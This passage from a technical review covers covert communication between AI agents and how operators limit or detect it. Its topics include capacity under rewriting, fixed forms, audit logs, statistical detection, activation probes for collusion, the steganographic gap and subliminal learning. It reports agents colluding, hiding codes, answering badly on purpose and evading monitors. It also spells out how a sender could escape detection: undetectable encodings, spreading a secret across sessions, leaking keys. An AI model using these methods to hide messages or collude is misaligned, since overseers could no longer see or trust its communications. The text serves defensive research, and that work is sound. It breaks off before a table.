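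A hidden message that has to survive editing uses only a small part of the available entropy. *STEAD* (2026) compares two methods built for this purpose. Per 1,000 tokens, they hid 14 to 84 bits in text with 3,480 to 7,780 bits of entropy, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the entropy. Watermarks, which let someone check later where a text came from, do about as well. Rinberg and colleagues put the best of them at roughly one bit for every 128 bits of entropy, or 0.8%. At these rates, a text with 500 bits of entropy would hide two to five bits.

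Agents have also improvised codes. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a sender chose one of four summaries of the same public report. The sender knew which of four secret values was correct and had instructions not to disclose it. The receiver tried to guess the value, and both learned only whether the guess was right. After 24 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents guessed correctly 95% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

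To convert such results into bits, suppose that a receiver picks the right one of 2ⁿ possible secrets with probability f, and that its mistakes fall evenly on the others. Each message then conveys

C = n − H(f) − (1 − f) log₂(2ⁿ − 1)

With four secrets, n is 2, and 95% accuracy gives 1.6 bits per message. In a second test, the sender wrote its own summaries, and accuracy reached 98.8%, or 1.9 bits. This figure is a lower bound on what the agents could have hidden in free text, because a test with only four secrets cannot measure more than two bits per message.

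### Rewriting as noise

Evaluators had two ways to reduce a channel they could not close. They could add noise, as fuzzy time did, or remove the sender's choices, as Lampson did when he proposed that the customer work out the bill. A second model that rewrites each message before delivery adds noise, because the receiver gets roughly the same facts in different words and can't be sure which words the sender chose.

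Roger and Greenblatt tested this in 2023. They wrote programs that hid random bits in a model's answers, usually GPT-4's, and had the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They used the formula above to estimate how much a matching decoder could recover. The most effective rewriter also saw the user's question and kept only what was relevant to it. They concluded that a model facing that rewriter, and a penalty for answers that looked abnormal, would find it very difficult to hide more than three bits per kilobyte. Similar answers from another model, Llama 2, had an entropy of about 615 bits per kilobyte, and three bits is about 0.5% of that ceiling.

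The three-bit figure depends on how good Roger and Greenblatt's programs were. They expected the programs to do better than any model could by itself, but the result is still only a lower bound on what can get through. The formula also counts a message with a single wrong bit as completely lost.

Later tests found that more hidden information can survive rewriting. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) studied a signal that used the associations of words to encode one of eight values in each sentence. Rewriting reduced the decoder's accuracy from 95.7% to 54.8%. Shportko estimated that this cut the hidden information from about 39 bits per kilobyte to about 14, which is still nearly five times Roger and Greenblatt's figure. At that rate, a 500-token message of about two kilobytes would carry some 28 bits instead of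 six.

Shportko's conditions were easier for the sender than Roger and Greenblatt's. Shportko did not penalise odd-looking text and used models from a single family to hide, rewrite and decode the information. Roger and Greenblatt deliberately chose a weaker model as the rewriter, reasoning that a model unable to recognise hidden information would also fail to preserve it.

Dineen and colleagues tested rewriting on agents that could adapt to it. They first had a separate Sol agent rewrite the final messages of ten pairs that had already developed a code. Accuracy dropped from 98.8% to 45%, and the information conveyed fell from 1.9 bits per message to 0.14. They then started three new pairs with rewriting in place from the first round. Although the senders never saw the rewritten messages, the receivers ended up guessing correctly 75% to 87.5% of the time, which corresponds to 0.8 to 1.3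 bits per message.

Three pairs is a small sample, but information theory predicts the same result, since a code that two agents developed without noise is unlikely to be the best one for a noisy channel. An operator who tests a rewriter only on existing codes will therefore overestimate how well it works. A sender can also spread a secret over many messages. At three bits per kilobyte, a 512-bit key would take about 85 messages of 500 tokens.

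Rewriting has drawbacks even when nothing is hidden. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it did little harm to worked solutions of mathematics problems, but on open-ended requests it made a judging model 8% less likely to prefer the answers to a reference. It also added about 5% to the price of using GPT-4 and about 50% to the waiting time. In Dineen and colleagues' test of established codes, only 28 of the 160 rewrites passed a check for changed facts, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from damage that an operator could not accept in real work.

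### Signals carried by meaning

A more basic objection is that a good rewriter preserves meaning, so it also preserves any signal in the meaning. Let S be what the text tells the reader, including which optional facts it mentions and how favourably it presents them. Since the text determines S, its entropy splits into two parts:

H(T | K) = H(S | K) + H(T | S, K)

A perfect rewriter would work from S alone, so it would remove everything the sender had hidden in the wording but nothing hidden in S.

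Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested this on summaries of loan applications. They trained a model to hide one bit about the applicant in a summary, and to recover it when deciding from the summary whether to approve the loan. They did this in six ways, two using layout, two using wording and two using meaning. A copy of the original model then rewrote 1,000 summaries of each kind. It worked under either mild instructions or aggressive ones, which told it to disrupt every possible hidden signal. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

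| Where the signal was | Original | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, first signal | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Layout, second signal | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| Wording, first signal | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Wording, second signal | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Meaning, first signal | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Meaning, second signal | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The applicant's finances alone predict about 70% of the decisions correctly, so results near that level may not involve hidden information. The 38% accuracy is worse than guessing, which suggests that part of the signal survived in reverse. A receiver that knew about the rewriting could have switched its answers and been right 62% of the time.

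Mild rewriting kept 46% to 74% of the original's pairs of neighbouring words and removed only one of the six signals, probably because it changed so little. Aggressive rewriting kept 17% to 30% of the pairs and disrupted all four signals in layout and wording, but hardly affected the two in meaning.

Aggressive rewriting also damaged the facts. A model compared 600 rewrites with their originals and found factual damage in 16% of the aggressive rewrites and 3% of the mild ones. For the worst of the six signals, the aggressive rate was 24%. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. Others replaced exact figures with vague phrases, which tended to obscure the reasons for rejecting an applicant. On summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive rewriting raised the accuracy of approvals from 71% to 74% and lowered the accuracy of rejections from 67%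 to 59%. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, so an operator who checked only that figure could miss the bias.

Roger and Greenblatt had expected some of this. A weak rewriter may detect that the choice of an example, or of a large prime number in a cryptographic program, could conceal something, but fail to produce a suitable replacement. In computer code, it may fail to determine whether swapping two steps is safe. They suggested penalising the sender for unusual choices, such as a non-standard example of an idea or a prime number that isn't from a common library.

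Anwar and colleagues also trained a rewriter to state hidden information openly. The original text came from a model that had learned to use code words while solving a puzzle about coin flips. They rewarded the rewriter when a model that didn't know the code words could use the new text as well as one that did, and penalised it for changing the informed model's answer. This nearly eliminated the informed model's advantage. Such a rewriter would help a monitor, but the receiver still gets the information, and training it requires a model that can already read the code.

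### Removing the choices

Layout is the easiest choice to remove. Ordinary software can put every heading and list into one standard style with almost no effort, which would erase both of the layout signals that survived mild rewriting.

Wording can be just as easy to standardize when a message has only one thing to report. In Dineen and colleagues' free-writing test, the public report never changed, so a single standard summary would have worked for every round. When they substituted one, the receiver's accuracy fell to 27.5%, close to chance. In the other test, the agents chose among four approved summaries that were also interchangeable, and used 1.6 of the two bits that the choice allowed. So agents may come much closer to the limit when they have a short list of approved messages than when they write freely. But the operator knows the list's limit in advance, and can reduce it to zero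 by cutting a list of equivalent messages to one.

Restricting an agent's vocabulary limits hidden communication less than it might seem, because with 1,000 permitted words a sender could in principle still convey almost ten bits per word, far more than in ordinary prose. The restriction helps by removing synonyms, so that the facts determine which word the agent has to use. The agent can still hide information in the order of its sentences and in its choice of which facts to include.

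Shorter messages can hide less information, unless the agent can compensate by sending more of them. Yang and colleagues found that text usually becomes more predictable as it goes on, so cutting a 500-token message to its first 50 tokens could leave more than a tenth of the entropy. The cut may also remove something the receiver needs.

Replaying a model's output with the same random seed reduces the token choices available for hiding data in free text, without changing the text. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible value after a replay. If each of those tokens has two options, a compromised server can hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token message.

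*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a check that combines evidence from many replies. On one model, the check never caught an attacker who knew the seed and hid 0.03 bits per token, even after 250 replies. At that rate, stealing a large model would be very slow, but stealing a 512-bit key would take about 34 messages of 500 tokens. Replay also works only against a tampered server, not against a colluding model.

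Fixed forms are the best answer to the objection about meaning because they limit both what an agent can mean and how it can say it. The deadline form's limit of 13.5 bits holds even if the agent falsifies every field to encode a hidden message. If the company's records already contain the date and the team, the scaffold can copy them into the form and leave the agent to choose only among the four statuses, which lowers the limit to two bits.

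Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing a channel's capacity can't bring it to zero while the channel remains useful. That is true of anything that depends on the agent's judgement. For example, a colluding agent asked to decide whether a contract is on track or at risk can decide falsely. But the argument doesn't apply to the date, because it is just as useful to the website agent when software has copied it from a database.

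Forms and similar restrictions can make agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL restricts messages less than a form does, but it still reduced agents' success on maintenance tasks. A form also has no place for a problem that its designer didn't foresee, such as a deadline that depends on a court ruling.

Adding free text for such cases brings back the entropy ceiling. Suppose 18 of the contracts agent's 20 messages are forms and two are notes of 100 tokens each. The forms could hide 243 bits, and the notes could hide 200 at one bit per token. Choosing which two messages to write as notes could add another 7.6 bits. The total would be about 451 bits, compared with 270 for twenty forms. If a person looked into the two unusual cases and wrote the notes, the total would drop to about 251 bits, but the company would have to pay for that person's time.

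## Auditing channels and detecting hidden messages

When a company cannot close a channel or make it slow enough, it can still watch for anyone using it. Evaluators of trusted systems called this auditing. The system records the operations that a known covert channel depends on, and an auditor later searches the log for signs that two programs have been signalling. Evaluators hoped this would deter users who expected to be caught.

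The TCSEC required only that systems be able to record the relevant events. It did not require anyone to turn the recording on, although the guideline advised doing so for channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Gligor pointed out that making recording optional weakened auditing as a deterrent.

### What an audit log can show

A log can reveal a covert channel in use only if it records when one program changed the shared variable and when another viewed it. Audit records at the time listed the program, the object it acted on, their security levels, the operation and the result. They had no field for the shared variable, so an auditor often had to guess which channel, if any, an operation was part of.

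The operator of a scaffold for AI agents can add the missing fields. For the package cache in the earlier example, each log entry could record which agent fetched which package, when, and whether the cache already had it. The auditor can then estimate how much information the channel carried. Suppose that in one day the website agent fetches 40 packages it has never fetched before. It learns at most one bit from each fetch about what the contracts agent has fetched, so these fetches carried at most 40 bits, however the agents encoded their messages.

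That figure is an upper limit on how much the agents could have sent, but it is not evidence that they sent anything. Two agents that work on related software will fetch many of the same packages for legitimate reasons. Gligor considered this problem fundamental, because the operations behind a covert channel also have innocent uses, and the log entries look the same in both cases.

The log may not show which program was the sender. When the website agent fetches a package, it could be receiving a bit or sending one, because the fetch also adds the package to the cache. In channels that work by filling up a resource, an error shows that a program found the resource full, but a success could mean that the program was reading a signal, sending one or just saving a file.

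An auditor also can't recover the message if the sender encrypts it first. Encrypted data looks random, so the auditor can't distinguish a stolen secret from noise. According to Gligor, the only pattern an auditor can safely dismiss is an unbroken run of 0s or of 1s. Investigators could read the messages that OpenAI agents exchanged through a package cache in July 2026, but the agents could have sent encrypted messages through the same channel.

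Two programs can exploit even that exception. Suppose the operation that creates a file checks the table of open files and then the disk, and reports the first one it finds full. The sender keeps the disk full throughout and fills the table only to send a 1. Every attempt by the receiver to create a file fails, with a table error for a 1 and a disk error for a 0. An auditor who examines either channel alone sees only an unbroken run of the same error, because the message is in the order of the two errors. Gligor's remedy, which he and Shieh had worked out for Secure Xenix in 1990, was to record more about the shared variables.

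Some timing channels are impractical to audit. A program that signals by running or staying idle makes no special request to the operating system, and a record of when every program ran would be enormous and full of innocent activity.

Free text presents the opposite problem. A log of the contracts agent's notes about deadlines contains every word, but to find a message hidden in the notes, a monitor has to judge whether an honest agent would have chosen different words.

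### Detection as a hypothesis test

Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* treats the detection of hidden messages as a hypothesis test that decides whether a message is innocent or contains a hidden part. A monitor can err by flagging an innocent message (a false alarm) or by letting a hidden one pass (a miss). Flagging more messages reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a detector's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate.

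How well any test can do depends on how different the two kinds of message are. Let P(m) be the probability that an honest sender writes message m, and Q(m) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin measured the difference by relative entropy:

D = Σ P(m) ln (P(m) / Q(m))

The sum covers every possible message, and D is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If D is at most ε, the hiding method is ε-secure. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and the method is perfectly secure.

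This one number limits every detector. A detector in effect picks a set of messages to flag, and if D is small, no set can be much likelier under Q than under P. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, gives the limit in this form:

catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

At ε = 0.005 nats, a monitor that accepts 1% false alarms can catch at most 6% of hidden messages. At ε = 0, it catches 1%, the same as if it flagged 1% of messages at random.

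Suppose the contracts agent normally opens its notes with "Hi" 70% of the time and "Hello" 30% of the time, independently in each note. It now hides encrypted bits in its greetings, using "Hi" for 0 and "Hello" for 1. Encrypted bits are about half 0s and half 1s, so "Hello" now opens about half the notes. The relative entropy between the normal and altered greetings is 0.082 nats per note, so a single note tells the monitor almost nothing, but relative entropy adds up over independent notes. If the monitor flags any batch of 20 notes with at least 12 "Hellos", it catches the sender 25% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time. With 100 notes and a threshold of 42, it catches the sender about 96% of the time, with false alarms still under 1%.

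If the monitor ran a fresh 1% test after every note, its chance of eventually raising a false alarm would be far higher than 1%. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard solution from sequential statistics. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each note by how much likelier that note is from a hiding sender than from an honest one. Each "Hello" multiplies the score by 0.5/0.3 and each "Hi" by 0.5/0.7. If the agent is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor keeps watching. With the hiding sender in this example, the score would reach 100 after roughly 50 notes. The calculation requires both sets of probabilities, which the monitor will rarely have.

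A better sender can hide a message without leaving any statistical trace. It can read its encrypted bits as a random number between 0 and 1, and write "Hi" if the number is below 0.7 and "Hello" otherwise. The greetings then have exactly their normal frequencies and convey 0.88 bits each on average, and an auditor can't detect the message however long the log is. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, analysed hiding methods that meet this condition. The few earlier methods hid almost nothing relative to the size of the data carrying the message, and Wang and Moulin proved that better performance was possible.

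Perfect security requires the sender to reproduce its innocent behaviour exactly. Software that controls a language model's sampling can do this because it has access to the model's probabilities. A model that only writes a note would have to match how it writes when it isn't hiding anything, and it may lack precise information about that.

### Messages that nobody has time to find

In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proposed a weaker condition. The two distributions may differ, as long as no monitor with a realistic amount of computing time can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

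A sender can hide a message in ordinary sentences by using a secret key and a function that turns any sentence into a 0 or a 1. Without the key, the results look random. To send a 1, the sender generates ordinary sentences until one gives a 1, which takes two tries on average, and sends that sentence. The receiver uses the same key and function to read the bit. Every sentence is one the sender might have written anyway. A monitor could try every key until one yields a message, but this would take far too long with a key of reasonable length.

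*Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, by Backes and Cachin, extends the computational approach to a sender who knows only the receiver's public key, so the two parties don't need to share a secret beforehand. Its model allows for a monitor that interferes with messages as well as reading them.

An AI agent that can run code could use such a scheme. Rose and colleagues cite work by Rippin and others in which language models implemented secure steganography with the help of coding environments. Even if the finished notes are impossible to tell from honest ones, an operator who also checks the scaffold's log could detect the scheme, because the log would show the agent drafting several versions of a sentence and running each through a function before choosing one.

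### The square root law

Most senders will be neither perfect nor protected by cryptography, so they can hide only a limited amount before a monitor has enough evidence to detect them. Filler analysed the square root law in a Binghamton University dissertation. The law states that the amount an imperfect sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of cover.

The greeting example shows why. The agent now hides bits in only some of its notes, chosen using a secret it shares with the receiver. In those notes, it still uses "Hi" and "Hello" equally often. In 100 honest notes, "Hello" appears 30 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Each note with a hidden bit raises the expected count by 0.2, so hiding bits in 11 notes raises it by about two, less than half the standard deviation. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would catch the agent only about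 3% of the time.

In 10,000 notes, the normal variation is about 46, ten times as large as in 100 notes, so the agent can hide bits in about 115 notes, also ten times as many, at the same risk of detection. Because there is a hundred times as much text, the safe rate falls from 0.11 bits per note to 0.011.

The same result follows from relative entropy. If the agent uses a small fraction f of its n notes, each note contributes about cf² nats, where c depends on how unusual its choices are. The total is cnf². To keep that below a fixed ε, f can be at most √(ε/cn), so the number of notes it can use is

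nf = √(εn/c)

At this level of caution, leaking a 512-bit key through greetings would take about 200,000 notes, or 10,000 tasks for an agent that sends 20 notes per task. The law does not protect against a one-bit signal, such as an instruction to bid high, because the agent can hide it in its first few notes at little risk.

The law gives the monitor a reason to keep long records. A sender that hides bits at a constant rate becomes easier to catch as the log grows, but only if the monitor combines the evidence. A monitor that starts afresh with each conversation may never have enough. For this reason, Ghanem expects that spreading a message over several sessions would be an effective way to avoid detection, and suggests linking each agent's records across sessions.

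The law does not apply to a perfectly secure sender, who can safely hide a total that grows in proportion to the amount of text. The law also assumes that the monitor knows what notes without hidden messages look like. If the company has only a rough idea of how often the agent normally writes "Hello", more notes will not make up for that.

### Looking for collusion from outside

Ghanem's study, submitted in August 2026, applies these ideas to agents from different companies that share a marketplace or another platform. The monitor cannot inspect the agents' models or their private instructions. If it sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages, the limit on its catch rate falls to

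catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ρε/2)

For 20 notes with hidden greetings, the limit is 92% when the monitor sees every note and 46% when it sees five of them.

The proposed detector does not look for a particular code, since colluders can change theirs. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- how well an agent's messages predict the outcome over repeated runs;
- whether the link between agents and outcomes disappears when the monitor shuffles the agents' identities;
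- unusual frequencies of words and phrases;
- the timing of messages and actions;
- the order of tool calls and the data in them.

A trained classifier turns this evidence into one score. The monitor sets the score threshold using runs with no collusion, so that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs would exceed it.

Ghanem plans to test the detector on a procurement auction, a ring of reviewers who promote one another's work, and a code review. An opposing system repeatedly rewrites the colluders' signaling code to lower the detector's score while keeping a minimum rate of communication. It has access to the detector's design but not to the runs used to set the threshold. This is a much better test than using a fixed code, because a detector can learn a fixed one.

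So far the study is only a design. Its tables list figures such as a 95% catch rate before the colluders adapt and 29% after eight rounds, but the paper labels them all as illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence that the detector works.

Ghanem predicts a threshold rate above which detection becomes feasible, which is reasonable for imperfect senders, but a perfectly secure sender can use all the entropy of its text without becoming detectable. The shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but in a real auction a supplier with lower costs will win more often, and shuffling the names would break that link too. The runs without collusion must therefore include suppliers that differ from one another as much as the real ones do.

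### Looking inside the models

An operator that runs the agents itself can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. A probe is a small classifier that detects a pattern in these numbers. Rose and colleagues at Oxford and other universities trained probes on discussions in which a committee of four agents voted and two of them had secret instructions to push a particular result. The 50 scenarios ranged from medicine to finance, and each had a colluding and an honest version.

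The monitor gets one score per agent and must detect whether some group is colluding, without knowing which. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 agents can form over a million. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and doubt that one exists. The highest individual score is the best evidence when one agent stands out strongly, but when two stand out slightly, it is better to compare their average with everyone else's. A third method ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

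Rose and colleagues then tried the probes, without retraining them, on games of blackjack. One agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to raise its bets. The two invented a new code before each of 20 colluding games, which were compared with 20 honest games. Each method was scored by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen colluding game above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

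Reading the conversation worked much less well. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour. Given a few examples, a Claude Sonnet judge caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

The probes were less reliable on other tasks, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best method detected only 38% of the colluding runs. The blackjack result is also less certain than it looks, because with only 20 honest games, a 1% false alarm rate means no false alarms.

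A larger doubt is whether the probes detect collusion or only the instruction to collude. In the committee discussions, every colluder had received that instruction and no honest agent had. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe trained by the Oxford method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text and ran the model again, so the probe had mostly detected the instruction rather than the agent's choice.

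They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and were free to join or refuse. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. At a 1% false alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of attempts before the vote. If 10 of every 10,000 tasks involved collusion, that version would raise about 105 alarms per 10,000 tasks, of which four or five would be correct.

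Detecting an instruction is still useful when the operator doesn't know it is there, for example because an attacker hid it in something the agent read. The probes also don't depend entirely on an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned some agents to pursue a collusive goal that no prompt mentioned, and their best probe separated these from honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995. However, at the threshold set on earlier data, it also flagged 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents, so an operator would have to reset the threshold for each new setting.

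Agents may also try to evade a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told the colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, the catch rate fell from 87% to 55%, though lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade the monitor.

### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

Cachin's definition compares suspicious text with innocent text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is circular for a language model, because collecting innocent examples of its writing requires already knowing which of its texts contain nothing hidden. Examples from another model may not help because models write differently.

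They propose measuring what a message enables its readers to do. The receiver is the agent that may know a code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt the same task with and without the message, and the steganographic gap is the difference between their improvements. Divided by the receiver's improvement, it becomes

gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement)

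A gap of 1 means that only the receiver benefits, and a gap of 0 means that both benefit equally.

To test whether the contracts agent is leaking customers' names, for instance, the company could give that agent's notes to both the website agent and a sentinel, and ask each to pick the right customer from a list. If the notes raise the website agent's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the gap is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75, so the notes contain something the sentinel cannot use. The company can learn this without decoding the notes or knowing how honest notes look, so the method could expose even a perfectly secure message.

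Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that tracked a series of coin flips, each acting as both sender and receiver. One model had learned to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Its notes raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The notes barely improved the accuracy of a sentinel that could decode none of the code words, giving a gap of 0.92. A sentinel that could decode "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29.

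The gap depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. A weak sentinel may miss information that is in plain view, which would look like steganography. Extra time to think helped sentinels work out the code words and reduced the gap. In another experiment, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 found more in the coded notes of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 than sentinels based on GPT-5 did, perhaps because related models share habits. This could hide a real problem, because if two agents' code comes from training that the sentinel shares, the gap may be close to zero even though no person can read the message.

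The choice of task also matters, because a test that uses customers' names will not reveal hidden prices. Anwar and colleagues showed this with a cipher that scrambled letters but left digits unchanged. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve arithmetic problems and large when it was to find certain remarks in the text. They recommend using a set of tasks based on the leaks the operator fears most.

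The method also works only if the receiver reveals what it knows during the test. An agent could deliberately answer badly, or store the information and use it weeks later. Answering badly is harder if the agent does not know how well the sentinel is doing, because it has to match the sentinel's performance to avoid suspicion. The method does not address long delays between receiving information and using it.

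### Collusion in plain view

All of these methods have trouble when colluding agents tell the truth in ordinary language. In the earlier example, a supplier's agent truthfully tells a rival's agent that the supplier's factory is full, which leads the rival to raise its bid. An audit log contains the whole exchange, unencrypted, but if the platform lets suppliers discuss delivery dates, the remark looks like any other permitted message.

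Under Cachin's definition, whether the hidden message can be detected depends on what honest suppliers say. If they mention a full factory just as often, the relative entropy is zero and no test of the messages can beat chance. If they rarely tell rivals about their capacity, a monitor can find the remark by its subject without looking for a code.

Experiments with probes have had mixed results. Shi and others ran an experiment in which agents reviewed each other's work and started to collude without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to the published records, and it scored 0.50, no better than chance. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment, in which a fault prevented agents from sending enough information for a proper check. At least one agent approved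 work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, but a model that read the agents' explanations found only two rounds in which they admitted doing so. Three of the five probe methods scored close to chance, and the best scored 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

Agents can find willing partners without a secret code. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) reports that agents did so through clues in ordinary public discussion, in some cases with no instruction to signal. Monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges. A vague remark may be enough for an agent looking for a partner, but too little for a monitor to act on without also flagging legitimate cooperation.

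The steganographic gap is zero for an openly readable statement, because the sentinel understands it as well as the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues found this with a model that had learned to write favourable summaries of some loan applications and unfavourable ones of others. That model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy. Their definition correctly excludes these summaries from steganography, but an operator who looked only at the gap would see no problem.

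The sentinel's own improvement is more useful here, because if suppliers' messages help the sentinel predict the winning price, they contain information about that price, whether or not anyone has hidden it. The company can then decide whether suppliers should be exchanging that information. The gap is useful again if the agents use the order of their remarks as a code, as in the earlier example of the factory and the weather, because only the receiver knows what the order means.

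A monitor can also ignore the messages and examine what the agents do. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of agents by measuring how far their actions serve a colluding subgroup. It distinguishes unprompted collusion, in which agents serve the subgroup without being told to, from collusion on paper, in which they set out to collude but their actions barely serve the subgroup. This approach works even when there is no hidden text, so it could detect agents that settle on high prices without communicating. Ghanem notes that it is weaker when collusion barely changes the outcome.

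An operator that controls the bidding agent can test directly whether a remark changed its bids by running the agent many times with the remark and many times without it, then comparing the results. This is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference test applied to a model, with repeated runs to allow for randomness. Rose and colleagues' stricter definition of collusion includes a similar condition, that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. They use a looser definition in practice because a monitor often cannot rerun events.

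If the agent bids high in 80 of 100 runs with the remark and in 30 of 100 without it, the remark clearly affected its bid. But useful messages also change what agents do, and an honest bidder might raise its price after learning that a competitor has no capacity. No statistical test can decide whether a remark's effect on a bid is collusion, so the platform has to state in advance which subjects competing agents may discuss and which information they may use in their bids.

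## What changes when sender and receiver are learned models

A test for hidden messages depends on how the sender and receiver behave, and learned models can behave in ways that nobody wrote down. A capacity bound holds whatever code they use, so the deadline form's limit of 13.5 bits covers any code that two agents learn in training. Schroeder de Witt doubts that anyone can fully confine learned agents but accepts that such bounds hold for them. The dispute is about how much harm a few bits can do.

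Evaluators also relied on four assumptions about the programs at each end of a channel:

1. Someone can read the program's code.
2. A specification states what the program should do.
3. If two programs share a secret code, a person planted it.
4. The system in use is the one that the evaluators examined.

None of these was always true of ordinary software. Evaluators could seldom read the attacker's Trojan horse, and vendors kept releasing new versions. But the exceptions were faults that someone could find or fix, whereas for learned models they are the normal case.

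### No readable code and no specification

An evaluator who suspected the payroll program in the earlier example could read it and find the lines that make it pause at a certain name. This doesn't work for a language model, because the short, readable software that runs it is the same whether or not the model hides messages. The difference is in the model's billions of weights. An operator can copy all of them, but nobody can generally identify which ones produce a hidden signal. Schroeder de Witt adds that an evaluator may be able to certify software that an agent writes, but this covers only part of what the agent does.

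The lack of a specification may be the harder problem. A customer who knows the vendor's prices can calculate the correct bill, so any other amount is suspicious. The contracts agent might have instructions to report deadlines clearly, but thousands of different notes would satisfy them. Training makes some of those notes much more likely than others, without anyone having chosen which.

According to Schroeder de Witt, tasks that reward cooperation usually have many equally good conventions, and accidents of training, such as the starting weights, determine which one the agents adopt. Someone who can't rerun the training can check that the agents solve the task, but generally can't predict their convention. Suppose two agents train together to hand over deadlines and come to list the most profitable customer first. Nobody asked for this order, and it reveals confidential information. An evaluator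 might not notice, because the order isn't specified anywhere.

### Subliminal learning

In the classical threat model, people write a code into both the sending and receiving programs. Learned models can share something that works like a code even though nobody wrote it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud et al., *Nature*, 2026) shows this through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data.

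*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

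The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training updated all of the student's weights, the student named the cat 3% of the time. The figure was 87% with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on had rank 1, so it could change each block of weights in only one direction.

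*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when all the weights could change, and concluded that it was too fragile to be a dependable channel. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. Students with high-rank add-ons also acquired the trait if they trained on more lists, or if a penalty kept them close to the original model. The effect is therefore not peculiar to LoRA, and restricting how far a student can move from its starting point may strengthen it. Even an effect that is strongest with LoRA is a practical concern, because LoRA is a common way to adapt a model.

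Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, which relies on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose a little training gives the teacher its love of owls by moving its weights from w to w + d. For an input x, such as a list of numbers, this changes the teacher's output by about J(x)d, where J(x) is a matrix that records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Now train the student, which still has weights w, to copy the teacher's output on x. If the training minimises the squared error, one step moves the student's weights by

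s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this is in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

s · d = η |J(x)d|²

The right side can't be negative. So if copying the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights at all, it moves them partly in the direction that produced the preference for owls, even though x has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step isn't guaranteed to point the same way.

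Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters, mostly with small models from a family called Pythia. Each student had a matching control, which trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students:

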